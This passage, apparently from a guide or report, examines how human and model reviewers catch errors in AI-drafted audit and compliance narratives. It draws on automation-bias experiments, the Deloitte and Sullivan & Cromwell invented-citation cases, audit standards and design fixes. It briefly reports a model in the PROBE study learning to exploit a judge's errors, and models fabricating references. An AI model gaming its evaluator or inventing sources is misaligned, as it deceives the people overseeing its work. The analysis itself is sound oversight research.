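If each item took ten minutes to check (also an invented figure), reviewing all 122 flags would take about 20 hours. Reading the 865 narratives that passed would take about 144 hours and reveal at most ten defects, or one for every 14 hours.

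A person can also notice things that no model in the chain could. A manager might remember that contractors follow a different process, or that IT was short of staff in the spring. But the summary has to mention access removal clearly enough to prompt the memory.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a system will need.

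### Accepting what the system produced

People often accept automated output without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied it in programmers, but their set-up resembles a chain with an automated checker. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, and automatic checks ran on the code. In two tasks, the code had a fault that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

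Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faults that made the checks fail. A person signing a summary is in much the same position with a narrative that has no flag as participants were with code that had passed its checks.

The six Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and the seven advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although these groups were small. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. A company choosing someone to sign off on access controls would probably do better with a person who knows how access works than with one who knows the AI tools.

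Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they caught the fault. A log of clicks and keystrokes is therefore weak evidence of a careful review, because it barely captures reading and thinking.

Auditors can be too accepting of tools that a colleague built. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners worked through a case where a data test had turned up a possible sign of fraud. Of those put in the position of having developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and raised it with their boss or the company's management, compared with only 26% of those who had inherited the test from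 someone else.

A third group inherited the test along with a memo explaining how a colleague had developed it, and 34% followed up. If the three groups were about equal in size, the memo made a difference of roughly five people, so its benefit is less certain than the harm from inheriting the test. Most people who inherited the test did not follow up, even though the warning sign was in plain view. The study used data analytics, not a language model, but the person at the end of a chain of automated reviews has usually inherited everything in it too.

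### When correcting takes more work than accepting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on a task close to audit work. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong.

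Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked an error were more likely to accept wrong figures than those who only had to mark it. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI best predicted how well they did, with sceptical participants catching errors more reliably. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in what looked like an unrelated survey.

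These people were members of the public with no audit training, but sign-off forms often have the same flaw. If approving an exception takes one click and disputing it takes a paragraph of explanation, people have a reason to approve it. The company could let the signer mark an item as doubtful and have someone else work out the answer.

A better display may not help reviewers as much as it seems to. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long record of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

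### Rare errors

People tend to miss things more often when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this prevalence effect in tasks such as finding abnormal blood cells. Someone who read a random sample of 50 passed narratives would have about a 55% chance of finding no defect, and might reasonably start to read faster.

A second person reading the same pile could easily develop the same habit. According to the paper, when several people see a similarly low rate, their errors can become correlated, much as two models' errors do.

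About 70% of the flags are false, so the person signing may get used to dismissing them, including a real one.

Expectations can also affect how thoroughly a model checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI drafts containing figures from company accounts, using a tool that displayed one line of the accounts at a time. When the researchers told the model that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true rate was 30%, it looked up an average of 7.2 fewer lines. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. These results are not direct evidence about people, but they are a reason not to tell a second checker that the first one is nearly always right.

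Alertness can return after a failure and fade again quickly. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The second figure comes from just six people. After participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the other three. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

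### Rejecting good advice

Auditors can also trust AI too little. Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes two experiments in which a specialist gave auditors advice. The researchers kept the specialist's qualifications and conclusion the same and varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had first thought about their weakest skills gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI, but those who had thought about their strongest skills did not.

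Gies Business (2026), the business school at the University of Illinois, describes the discounting as a defence against a threat to the auditors' sense of competence. In the second experiment, auditors who thought about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than a neutral group did. This was an improvement because the advice was good, but the results can't rule out that the exercise also makes auditors more willing to accept bad advice, which could do harm.

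### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The Department of Finance later released documents that include a letter from Deloitte explaining how false references got into the report.

The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. The errors came from two other uses at the end of the project, which Deloitte called "publishing related tasks". Staff used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI platform, MyAssist, to shorten a court case summary they had already prepared. They also used the tools to complete draft citations from a source list and put them in the right style.

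Deloitte had trained the team to review all AI output against the source materials. According to the letter, a review of the output corrected some errors but missed others. The letter does not say who did the review or whether they looked up each source.

On 22 August 2025, a journalist sent the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of problems that a welfare academic had found in the report. The enquiry, which the department later released, lists two books that do not exist, one of them cited on five pages. Their supposed author is a real scholar who had written blog posts with similar titles. Another reference gave the right author, journal and issue for a real article but the wrong title. Someone checking only whether the references looked complete would have had no reason to question any of these.

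The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI had caused them. It also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte repaid about US$60,000. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that Deloitte's report had cost $290,000 and that the original version contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

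Deloitte then had the report reviewed again under its chief risk officer. It corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and told the department that none of the changes affected the findings or recommendations. That may well be true, since the errors it described were in supporting material. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and its deputy secretary wrote that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the analysis.

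### A law firm's second review

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologised to a judge for a court filing that contained references invented by AI. In the letter, published by Above the Law (2026), the firm admitted that its staff had not followed its AI policy. Its separate procedure for reviewing legal citations also missed the invented references, along with other errors that seem to have been made by people.

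Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Sullivan & Cromwell's letter to the US court did not name the AI program. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the filing had about 42 inaccuracies and that the opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the problem.

In both cases, outsiders found what the firms' own reviewers had missed. The welfare academic knew the literature, and the opposing lawyers had a strong incentive to look for faults. But both cases are public because the review failed, and nobody reports the invented references that reviewers catch, so these cases don't show how often such reviews work.

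### Large firms' stated safeguards

PwC says it tests and validates its AI systems, monitors their performance, and builds human accountability and review into their development and use. In *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*, Cohn (2026) reported in September that the firm was expanding its use of AI while keeping it under control. These statements describe PwC's intentions, and PwC's page gives no figures for how many errors its reviewers catch.

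According to OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, researchers at GPTZero found fake footnotes and invented citations in four PwC Middle East reports published between 2024 and 2026. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, also found false case studies in a KPMG report on AI agents in June 2026. A writer in AB magazine thinks it almost impossible that KPMG published its report without any review, and more likely that the review was too vague. All five reports were marketing publications, which may get less scrutiny than an audit.

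Most companies now have an AI policy, but far fewer test whether it works, Klokner (2026) writes in *AI in the Audit Room*. Internal auditors often find errors in AI output only after it has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

### Rules for external auditors

The applicable rules depend on who is signing and for what purpose. A firm auditing a company listed in the United States must follow the PCAOB's standards, most of which do not mention language models. Under AS 1105, the auditor must obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence. An auditor who uses information from the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls over it.

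A checker's verdict of "met" is no evidence that IT closes leavers' accounts on time. The ticket log is better evidence, but the auditor would still have to check whether its list of 25 leavers is complete, perhaps by comparing it with payroll records.

The PCAOB has added requirements for software-assisted analysis that apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use software to select items for investigation when testing the accounts must consider whether those items are misstatements or point to a weakness in a control. A summariser that drops some of the items without notice would make this difficult.

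AS 1201 makes the partner in charge responsible for the audit and for supervising the team. The level of supervision needed depends partly on the risk and on each team member's knowledge and skill. The standard is about people, so supervisors have to review a model's output as part of the work of the person who used it.

Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors, says the file for AI-assisted work should contain more than the names and dates that AS 1215 requires. It should also explain why the set of records the agent worked from was complete, how the agent selected items, and what the preparer did when a result didn't match. This is sensible advice, although a name and a date still don't prove that anyone read the file carefully. Fieldguide also reports that the PCAOB has raised concerns with audit committees that automation may make auditors complacent and that new auditors may struggle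 to learn how to challenge AI.

The American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body, published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. The aid warns that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism, according to Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. It also advises auditors to find out early in an audit how far the client's reporting relies on AI, so an auditor who receives the leaver narrative should ask whether a model wrote it.

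The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. People remain accountable for audit quality, as Hinks (2026) reported in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* explains that the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible under existing standards, ISQM (UK) 1 and ISA (UK) 220. The FRC calls the guidance a "conceptual foundation" for its future work, so more detailed expectations may follow.

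According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the safeguards described in the guidance include testing and validating a system, certifying it for use, training staff and reviewing its output effectively. A firm could do all of these and still not know how many defects its reviewers miss, unless it tested the reviewers as well as the software.

### Rules for internal auditors, banks and users of high-risk AI

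Internal auditors who follow the Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, must document their work well enough for another competent person to repeat it and reach the same results. A language model may give a different answer when run again on the same input, so the file should include the model's version, its instructions, the documents it received and its original output. The head of internal audit may delegate supervision but remains responsible for it.

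In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on US banks' use of models, known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, know the subject and have enough influence to get changes made. They also asked that the people who validated a model have some independence from those who developed or used it. Regulators have since been revising their approach, so a bank should check which text now applies to it and whether that text covers language models.

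Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or stop them. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The experiments above suggest that awareness won't be enough, since Dissanayake's participants knew the checks were incomplete and still relied on them.

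The EU originally planned to apply Article 14 from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A system that compares control narratives with a policy is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the leaver chain would fall outside Article 14 whichever date applies. That could change if the company used the results to evaluate individual employees.

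In its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration told a small drug manufacturer in Michigan that it had broken the rules by using AI agents to write specifications, procedures and production records without proper human review. Inspectors also found that the company had not validated its manufacturing process before selling its products. The company replied that it had not known validation was required because the AI agent's output had not included the requirement.

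Reviewing the documents might not have revealed that omission. The reviewer would have needed to know the regulations independently of the AI, just as the person signing the leaver summary would need to know about the ticket log.

### Whether a second model counts as a reviewer

None of these rules treats a second model as an independent reviewer. Each assigns the review or the responsibility for it to people.

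| Source | Who reviews or answers for the work |
|---|---|
| PCAOB's AS 1220 | A partner or someone of equivalent rank, or a qualified individual from outside the firm |
| FRC guidance | The audit firm and the partner in charge |
| Global Internal Audit Standards | The head of internal audit, who may delegate supervision to a qualified person |
| SR 11-7 | Objective, informed parties with enough influence to get changes made |
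| Article 14 of the AI Act | People able to understand, override and stop the system |
| FDA's letter | An authorised human representative of the company's quality unit |

The AI Act requires a second check in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

SR 11-7 comes closest to giving a second model a role. It recommended benchmarking, in which a bank compares one model's output with another's and investigates the differences. It treated a close match as evidence in the first model's favour but warned that the match could give the bank false comfort, which is consistent with the evidence on correlated errors between models.

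A company can add a second checking model as an extra control, but it can't record that model's approval as the independent review a standard requires. A person still has to evaluate both models' output, and an auditor who relies on that output needs a reason to think it reliable. Agreement between the models is a weak reason unless someone has measured how often both are wrong on the same item.

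Independence in auditing also means having no stake in the result. Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, reported in November that the FRC had warned firms not to exaggerate what their AI can do in order to sell clients additional services. Although a model has no fees to protect, the firm that chooses and configures it has a financial stake.

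Reuters reported in December 2026 that six AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might well use a language model to read a developer's safety records, and the best one available could be the developer's own. The auditor, though independent of the developer, would then depend on its product to find its mistakes.

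## Design changes that catch more errors

In the original leaver chain, only the drafter has the interview notes and no model has the ticket log. The company could give both to every stage and make the drafter cite a source for each claim, such as a line of the notes or a ticket number. The false sentence "HR notifies IT of each departure" would then have either no citation or a citation to a line about managers asking for closure. A program can confirm that the line exists, but a person or a model still has to read it to check that it supports the claim.

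### Evidence at every stage

Giving a checker more evidence can remove many false flags. The annotators in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found 26 factually correct answers that an incomplete answer key had marked wrong. Judges with only the key gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, judging by the key alone accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones. A checker that has only the policy is in a similar position when it flags the phrase "a manager", and a list of who can grant access might settle the question.

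The checker also has to use what it receives. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the right answer in the key with a wrong one and told models to grade against the key. Grading became much less reliable because the models relied on their training instead, and common changes to the prompt didn't fix this. A company's policy sets the standard however unusual it is, so a checker shouldn't override it, even if ignoring a false answer key may be sensible.

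The drafter shouldn't choose the checker's evidence. *Grading the Graders* (2026) traces every verification failure it catalogued to the material the verifier worked from. One verifier got all 42 of its unit tests right, but the model it was checking gave it the wrong sub-problems. In the leaver chain, a program could attach the log to the control before any model runs.

### One record for many policies

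Resending long logs of AI agents' work to a model for every policy is expensive. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested an alternative on 900 logs. A writer model reads each log once, without seeing any policy, and produces a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did. A reader model later checks each policy using only the ledger. One such policy forbids emailing anyone whose address the user never mentioned.

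The researchers measured how often the reader ranked a record with a violation above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Reading a prose ledger was significantly more accurate than rereading the full record with the same model on four of eight sets of policies, and there was no significant difference on the other four. In one set, the score on policies that combine several facts was 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 without it. Checking eight policies took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with the ledger and 240,000 with rereading. For a single policy, the ledger used slightly more tokens than rereading.

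Adding the full action log to the ledger lowered the score by 0.086 on one set and 0.131 on another, so a checker may do best with a short record of the relevant facts, as long as the company keeps the full log for anyone who needs it.

The company needs to keep the full record, because every later check of the ledger will miss any fact the ledger left out. The prose ledgers included the recipient, amount or file for 71% of the actions that had one, compared with only 30% for a more rigid format. In one case, the rigid format combined ten purchases into a single line and omitted the amount needed to apply a spending rule. Ledgers also worked less well than full records for policies about what a message said, and they often didn't show whether the user or the agent had acted.

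A ledger entry such as "IT closed 25 accounts, some of them late" would leave the nine days out of every future check. An ordinary script would be safer for a ticket log with clear columns. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a script scored higher than the prose ledger on policies about single actions when the agents' logs recorded the details of each action. On one set, the script scored 0.963 and the ledger 0.938.

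### A second answer before the draft

Reperforming a control is the strongest of the PCAOB's usual tests. A second checker can do something similar by working from the evidence before it receives the draft narrative. It would use the notes, the log and the policy to answer fixed questions such as "Who tells IT that someone has left?" and "What deadline does IT work to?" A program or a person would then compare its answers with the narrative and flag the differences.

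Design changes can address a reviewing model's tendency to follow an earlier opinion. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested how prior scores affect later judges. In one condition, the share of outputs that Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted fell by 22.3 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 14.4. For two Llama models, any change was too small to distinguish from chance.

A checker that answers for itself is only as good as its own answers. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats a judge with no answer key, scoring guide or outside evidence as a solver whose verdict depends on whether its own answer matches the one it is grading. Let *c* be the chance that the judge's answer is right and *k* the number of possible answers. If the judge accepts only matching answers, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, then:

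chance of accepting a right answer = *c*

chance of accepting a wrong answer = (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1)

A checker that re-answers four-option questions and is right 80% of the time would accept only 6.7% of wrong answers but reject 20% of right ones.

The low miss rate depends on the judge's mistakes being independent of the ones it is checking. The paper assumes they are, but they often aren't. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images by hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again. The model rarely reached the right answer this way, and 79.0% of its new answers were compatible with the original error. A checker from another model family might do better, since *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong answers from their own family.

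The medical study proposes having a fresh observer check the detail on which two answers differ, without seeing either answer. For the leaver control, "On what date did IT close this account?" is probably a better question than "Did IT comply?" The company should also save the second checker's answers before anyone compares them. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, a model that had already answered correctly could still abandon its answer after receiving another model's message.

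In the leaver example, the main benefit is catching the false sentence about HR, which the original checker passes. A checker that had read only the notes would answer that managers notify IT. This approach requires a second full reading of the evidence and time to review differences that turn out to be only wording. If the notes never mention payroll accounts, both models will miss them.

### Fixed tests for exact rules

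Applying the one-day rule requires no judgement once someone has defined its terms. A program can count the business days between each leaver's departure and removal, and flag any count above one.

The program should start from HR's list of leavers, because someone whose account IT never closed may have no ticket. Somebody must also decide whether the count starts on the last day worked or the last day on the payroll, and which public holidays apply. A second test could compare the name on each quarterly access review with the list of people who can grant access. This would show whether the reviewer could also grant access, which the term "a manager" leaves unclear, but only for reviews that took place.

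*PROBE* shows that a model can raise many false flags when it judges rules that a program could test. The researchers trained a small model to pose as a customer of a flight-booking agent and provoke breaches of 20 policies. Fixed tests scored 16 of the policies, and during training a judge that included a language model scored the other four. Only 24% of that judge's flags were right overall, and none were right on the rule that the agent must get explicit confirmation before changing a booking.

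Running the judge again on the same cases would not have revealed the problem, because it gave the same label more than 90% of the time. One version of the customer model also learned to exploit the judge's errors. During its training, the judge's flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but the fixed test confirmed none of them. When the researchers rescored everything with fixed tests, their best customer models had exposed 11 policies instead of 12, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

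*PROBE* warns that its fixed tests may miss breaches that depend on meaning rather than exact wording. For instance, a test that searches for internal fare codes could miss an agent that explains the pricing tiers in its own words. Likewise, a test that looks for a number of days in the leaver narrative would flag "promptly" but pass "within one business day of receiving the weekly list", even though that wording can leave an account open for more than a week.

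A test can also report no problems because the activity it checks rarely or never happened. The booking agent in the study hardly ever made a booking, so the test of the passenger limit had almost no bookings to check. The access-review test would also report no problems if nobody had carried out a review, unless it flagged missing records.

### Turning policy text into tests

Writing a test by hand for every rule in a long policy is slow. *AudAgent* automates this work for privacy policies. Four models separately extract each type of data that a policy covers and the rules for collecting, using, sharing and keeping it. The system keeps the data types that at least three models found. A program then checks an AI agent's behaviour against the resulting rules while the agent works.

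If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, agreement between three of the four would raise confidence in an item to about 94%. The researchers call this independence idealised, and models do share errors. Voting can also discard a correct item. Only DeepSeek found the category for temporary chats in OpenAI's privacy policy, where it appeared in the section on data retention. A three-vote threshold would exclude it from the final rules.

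A compliance chain would be safer if it kept every rule that any model finds and had a person review those with few votes. *AudAgent* suggests manual review when agreement is low, but the reviewer would also need to see the discarded items.

Even if the program applies the rules exactly, it can miss violations because it first has to recognise the data. On two sets of 100 examples, *AudAgent* detected 75% and 52% of the personal details. It ran quickly, taking 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per task after a start-up delay of nearly four seconds. A compliance version would have the same weakness if a model had to extract the departure dates from emails before the program could compare them.

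Formal proof has a similar limit. *Grading the Graders* describes a system in which Lean, a proof checker, verifies each step of an argument, but a language model writes the statements to be proved. If the model translated a deadline of "one business day" as "one week", even a perfect test would pass work that was several days late.

### Which policy the checker used

A checker can apply a test correctly and still give the wrong answer if it uses last year's policy limit. The company can reduce this risk by storing each version of a policy with its start and end dates, and recording in every verdict which version the checker used. A hash, a short code computed from the document's text, would show later whether anyone had changed the document.

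*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of this kind that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. A person had to approve each policy document before the AI agents could use it. For each retrieval, the system recorded the document, its hash and the time. A case number linked every step, so an auditor could reconstruct the basis for a decision. The team had to modify every existing tool to carry that number.

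The system still applied an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but nobody had yet approved the new document for the agents, which kept requiring the check until internal audit noticed. The paper is inconsistent about the sequence. It attributes the failure to the wait for approval but elsewhere describes the approval step as a remedy for the same failure. Either way, an approval step that keeps out bad documents can still leave an outdated one in use.

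The paper proposes treating a new rule version that awaits approval as a warning about the current one, and sending affected cases to a person instead of deciding them under the old rule. That is a sensible default, but an update to the access policy could send every narrative about access to the same few people at once. Delays were already noticeable. About four in five applications finished the same day, but the rest took up to a week. Before the agents were introduced, applications typically took two to three days.

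Outside rules change too. Guda and colleagues report that in April 2026 US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and AI agents. A review chain with only the 2011 text in its document index would keep citing the outdated guidance.

Recording the policy version would let the company catch a narrative that the checker had passed under the old limit of five business days, and list every other narrative checked against the same text. It would find none of the three defects in the leaver example, and it can't show that the approved policy is good or that the checker read it correctly. Guda and colleagues make a similar point about their own records, which can fully document a wrong decision.

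### When the checker is unsure

A checker could pass or flag only the narratives it is confident about and send the others to a person. It is hard to decide how confident the checker must be. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set this threshold using examples that people had already judged, which lets them guarantee a minimum level of agreement with human verdicts.

Their judges chose the better of two texts. The method compares a judge's verdicts on a sample with the choice most people made. It begins with the judge's most confident verdicts and calculates an upper limit on how often such verdicts could be wrong, allowing for the size of the sample. It then lowers the confidence threshold step by step, and stops before that upper limit exceeds the error rate the user will accept. Formally, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample:

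P(judge agrees with people, given that its confidence is at or above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the acceptable error rate and δ is the risk that the guarantee fails. The sample has to be fairly large. If the judge made no mistakes on *n* accepted items, the upper limit on its error rate is 1 − δ^(1/*n*). With δ at 10%, it takes 22 items without a mistake to support a limit of 10%, and 230 to support a limit of 1%.

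Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with 500 human-judged examples and a target of 90% agreement. A cheap model judged first and passed doubtful cases to stronger ones. Together, the models settled 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo never met the target when it had to judge every case. When the researchers relied on its confidence without adjustment, it met the target in only 42.0% of the splits, because it was overconfident. Newer models could probably settle more cases.

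Later work adds steps before a person gets involved. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches for evidence when it is uncertain, and refers the item to a person only if the evidence doesn't resolve the uncertainty. This suits a compliance chain, where doubt about a narrative often means a document is missing. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has the judge produce a shortlist of possible answers and pick one only when the method can certify the choice. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among the verdicts a system accepts.

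An audit department could easily misread such a guarantee, because with the assumed figures, a checker that confidently passed everything could meet a 95% target without finding any defects. The company should instead limit the share of *passed* narratives that have a defect. For the assumed checker, this share is about 1.2%. The guarantee also assumes that new narratives resemble the sample, so the company would need a fresh sample after a major policy change.

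Disagreement between two checkers is another possible trigger. The table uses the assumed figures and an error correlation of 0.4 for both misses and false alarms.

| Invented figures | Defective narratives | Sound narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers flag | about 35 | about 44 |
| Only one flags | about 10 | about 103 |
| Neither flags | about 5 | about 804 |

If only the disagreements go to a person, that person reviews about 112 narratives to find about ten defects, which takes roughly 19 hours at the assumed ten minutes each. No one reviews the five defects that both checkers passed. Adding the second checker also raises the number of flagged narratives from 135 to about 191, and about three quarters of those flags are false.

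### The leaver control in an improved chain

The original checker should already flag both wording defects. The changes mostly help the company find out what that wording conceals and reveal the late removals. The table applies each change separately to the invented example.

| Change | "Promptly" | "A manager" | Three late removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and log at every stage | Reveals IT's deadline, if the notes give one | Reveals the reviewer, if the notes name one | Visible, but the checker may overlook them |
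| Second answer without the draft | Finds any deadline in the notes | Finds any name in the notes | May find them if it has the log |
| Fixed tests | Catch the missing number of days | Show whether past reviewers could grant access | Catch all three |
| Recorded policy version | No effect | No effect | Confirms which limit to apply |
| Doubtful items go to a person | The person asks IT for the deadline | The person asks who reviews access | No effect unless something else raises them |

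Suppose the company makes all five changes. The date test reports three late removals before any model runs. The checker marks the deadline and the reviewer as "not shown", and a person asks IT about both. IT replies that it aims for one business day and that the head of the service desk, who can also grant access, does the reviews. Neither checker could have determined from the narrative that the deadline was an error in the document and that the choice of reviewer breaks the policy.

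These findings could still be lost in later stages, so the company would also need checks that the work must pass before each handoff, and a comparison of the summary with the exception list by item number.

If the company could afford only one change, it should probably be the date test. The test costs little once HR and IT agree on the definitions, and it finds the defect that left former employees with access. Getting an independent answer from the second checker is harder to justify for all 1,000 narratives, so the company could reserve it for controls where a plausible but false description would do the most damage, and give a person time to resolve the disagreements.

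## Estimating what the whole chain misses

The date test would find the late removals, but the company would still not know how many of the 50 visible defects get through the rest of the chain. In the assumed figures, the checker finds 80% of them and the summary keeps 90% of the true flags. Suppose the person signing then acts on 90% of the real defects in the summary, another invented figure. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of defects that someone deals with:

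end-to-end detection = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 64.8%

That is about 32 of the 50 defects, although no single stage falls below 80%. Each stage's rate must be measured on the defects that reach it, so the person's 90% has to come from real summaries, not from a test that supplies the full narratives.

| Invented figures | Defects dealt with, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original chain | about 32 |
| Second checker added, error correlation 0.4 | about 36 |
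| Summary keeps every true flag | 36 |
| Both changes | about 40 |

The table assumes that the summariser and the person handle the second checker's extra flags as well as they handled the original list, which is doubtful. A program that compares the summary with the exception list should gain nearly as much as the second checker for far less money.

A company can count its flags, but it has to estimate its misses. There are three main ways to do this.

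### Planting known defects

The company can put known errors, called seeded defects, into the input and count how many the person signing acts on. It might change "one business day" to "five business days" in a sound narrative, record the change, and follow it through every stage. This directly measures how many seeded errors the whole chain catches and shows where the missed ones were lost. Someone must remove the seeded errors before anyone relies on the narratives.

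If the checker finds 40 of 50 seeded defects, its detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Suppose people also confirm 40 real defects among its flags. If the checker finds 80% of real defects, there are 50 in total and it missed ten, but if it finds only half of them, there are 80 and it missed 40.

Real errors do seem harder to find than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. When the researchers planted errors in correct answers, the checks that used a model as a judge led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of the altered answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the system also withheld more than a third of the correct answers before anyone altered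 them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that every AI review system it tested did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on contradictions that a model had inserted.

The database study also shows why planted errors should be tracked to the end of the chain. In 58 cases, the judge detected a planted error in how the answer combined figures, but 11 of those answers still passed on their overall score.

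The choice of seeded errors can change the result a great deal. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a general-purpose model reviewer found 11 of 27 planted defects. It caught five of the six errors in naming reporting frameworks but only one of the nine breaches of style conventions, so a different mix would have produced a very different total. A model can also miss absurd errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, the model recognised only one of four random passages that the researchers had pasted into its table.

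Seeding one defect per narrative may also make the checker look better than it is. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), two models audited records with two planted breaches each. Depending on the test, they reported exactly one breach in 62% to 100% of cases and both in no more than 33%. The leaver narrative has two wording defects, so some seeded narratives should have two as well.

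The company should run the seeds through the chain in batches of the usual size. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) had a model look for planted errors in documents. The model found 50% of them in single documents and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large ones. On the large batches it also reported errors that nobody had planted, such as a "telepathic squirrel", so the company should check every reported seed against its own list of seeds.

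Old mistakes probably make better seeds than invented ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four software requirements documents. The researchers had put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document, including defects its writers had made and defects uncovered in later work. A company could do the same with defects from past audits. These would look natural, but they would all be defects that somebody had already been able to find.

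Seeding defects in fifty otherwise sound narratives would also double the share with a defect, from 5% to 10%. Because defects would be more common, the person signing might appear more careful in the test than they usually are. Seeding a few defects each month would disturb the work less.

### Re-examining narratives that passed

The company can instead draw a random sample of the 865 narratives that the checker passed and have someone read them against the policy. This finds real defects, but there are only ten to find. Reading a sample of 100 would take about 17 hours at the assumed ten minutes each, and the sample would contain no defect about 29% of the time.

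Finding no defects in a sample is weak evidence that there are few. Even with 24 defects among the 865 narratives, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten defects, the reader would need to read about 220 narratives, which would take about 37 hours. The estimate would still be rough, because one defect in a sample of 100 gives an estimate of about nine misses, while two give about 17.

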